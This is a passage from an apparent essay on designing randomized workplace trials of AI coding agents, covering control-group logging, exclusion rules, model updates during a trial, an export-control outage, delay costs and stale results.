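Logging matters most for the control group, because companies tend to record only the use of tools they provide. In Accenture's abandoned trial, there is no data on the control group's use of Copilot before October 2023, six months after the trial began. If some of them had used it earlier, the scaled-up estimate was calculated using the wrong difference in usage between the groups. In trials of agents, the logs should also cover rival products.

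The plan should also include rules for excluding people. Cui and colleagues dropped 24 people at the manufacturer who had used Copilot before their invitation. People in late waves had more time to start early, so the rule removes keen users mainly from those waves. The bias is negligible with 24 people out of 3,054, but the same rule would bias the result at a company where a fifth of the staff already use agents privately.

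### When the agent changes halfway

During a six-month trial of a coding agent, the agent's underlying model will probably change several times. The comparison stays fair because both groups work over the same dates, but the result averages the effects of the different models. If the agent raises output by 10% for the first three months and a better model raises it by 30% for the next three, the trial will show a gain of about 20%, which is not the effect of either model.

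If the supplier allows it, a company can freeze the agent's version during the experiment. This gives a clear answer, but about a product the company may no longer use by the end. For a decision about whether to buy, it usually makes more sense to let the agent update as normal and define the treatment as access to the current version. The company should log the version each person used every day, and state in advance that it will also report results before and after major releases. Those separate results will be less precise, and a difference between them may come from people's growing experience with the agent as well as from the new model.

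The control group's tools also change. If an update adds an agent to the code editor that everyone already has, the difference in access to agents between the groups shrinks immediately, and so does the intention-to-treat effect.

Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written news article, describes a natural experiment that began when a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. Until 1 July, Claude Code users had to work with older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard studied the interruption and found that the number of changes developers merged stayed almost the same.

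If that holds more widely, a change of model affects a trial less than one would expect from the models' benchmark scores. But two and a half weeks is a short time, and because everyone lost the model at once, the comparison is only before-after. If such an outage happens during a trial, researchers should keep participants in their randomly assigned groups, report results for the whole period, and then repeat the analysis without the affected weeks.

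When a new model comes out, a company can randomise again to test whether it is better than the old one, giving half of the agent's users the new version a month early. Everybody keeps an agent, and the company can compare the two versions over the same dates.

### Delay, refusal and old results

The usual objection to a trial is that it delays any gains from the agents. If agents raise output by 20%, a company that withholds them from 300 developers for six months loses the equivalent of 30 developer-years of work. In Cui and colleagues' study, the length of each company's trial depended partly on how willing its managers were to postpone Copilot.

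But the loss is that large only if the agents work that well, which the company does not know. Agents are also expensive. At the rate the company with the doubling target was paying for Claude Code in April 2026, providing it to 600 people would cost about $6.2 million a year. Many companies also cannot equip everyone at once, because security checks and training take months. If a rollout would be gradual anyway, a company loses almost nothing by drawing lots for the order.

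METR found that many developers now refuse to work without AI, which makes it harder to randomly assign them to do so. A trial can avoid this problem by recruiting people who have not yet adopted an agent, as the social-science trial did, but its results then describe a shrinking and unusual group. A company can instead let everyone keep their current tools and randomise access to a better one, but it then learns only what the better tool adds.

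A company can also let everyone use the agent and randomise who receives encouragement, such as training or reminders. Encouragement can change behaviour, as Microsoft's two emails did, but its effect on use may be small. If it raises use by 20 percentage points, detecting a 20% gain among users takes about 7,500 people per group under the earlier assumptions, so only the largest companies could run the experiment.

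Results can also be out of date when they arrive. Cui and colleagues' data on Copilot were collected before developers had agents, and the journal version appeared more than two years after the trials ended. The social-science trial was quicker, taking nine months from launch in March 2026 to publication in December, but the models had changed by then too. A company that analyses its own logs can have an answer within days of the last month's end. It can also keep the experiment going by holding back each major upgrade from a small random group of teams for a few weeks, with a different group each time. This keeps any team from falling far behind and gives the company a series of estimates for the tools it is using at the time.
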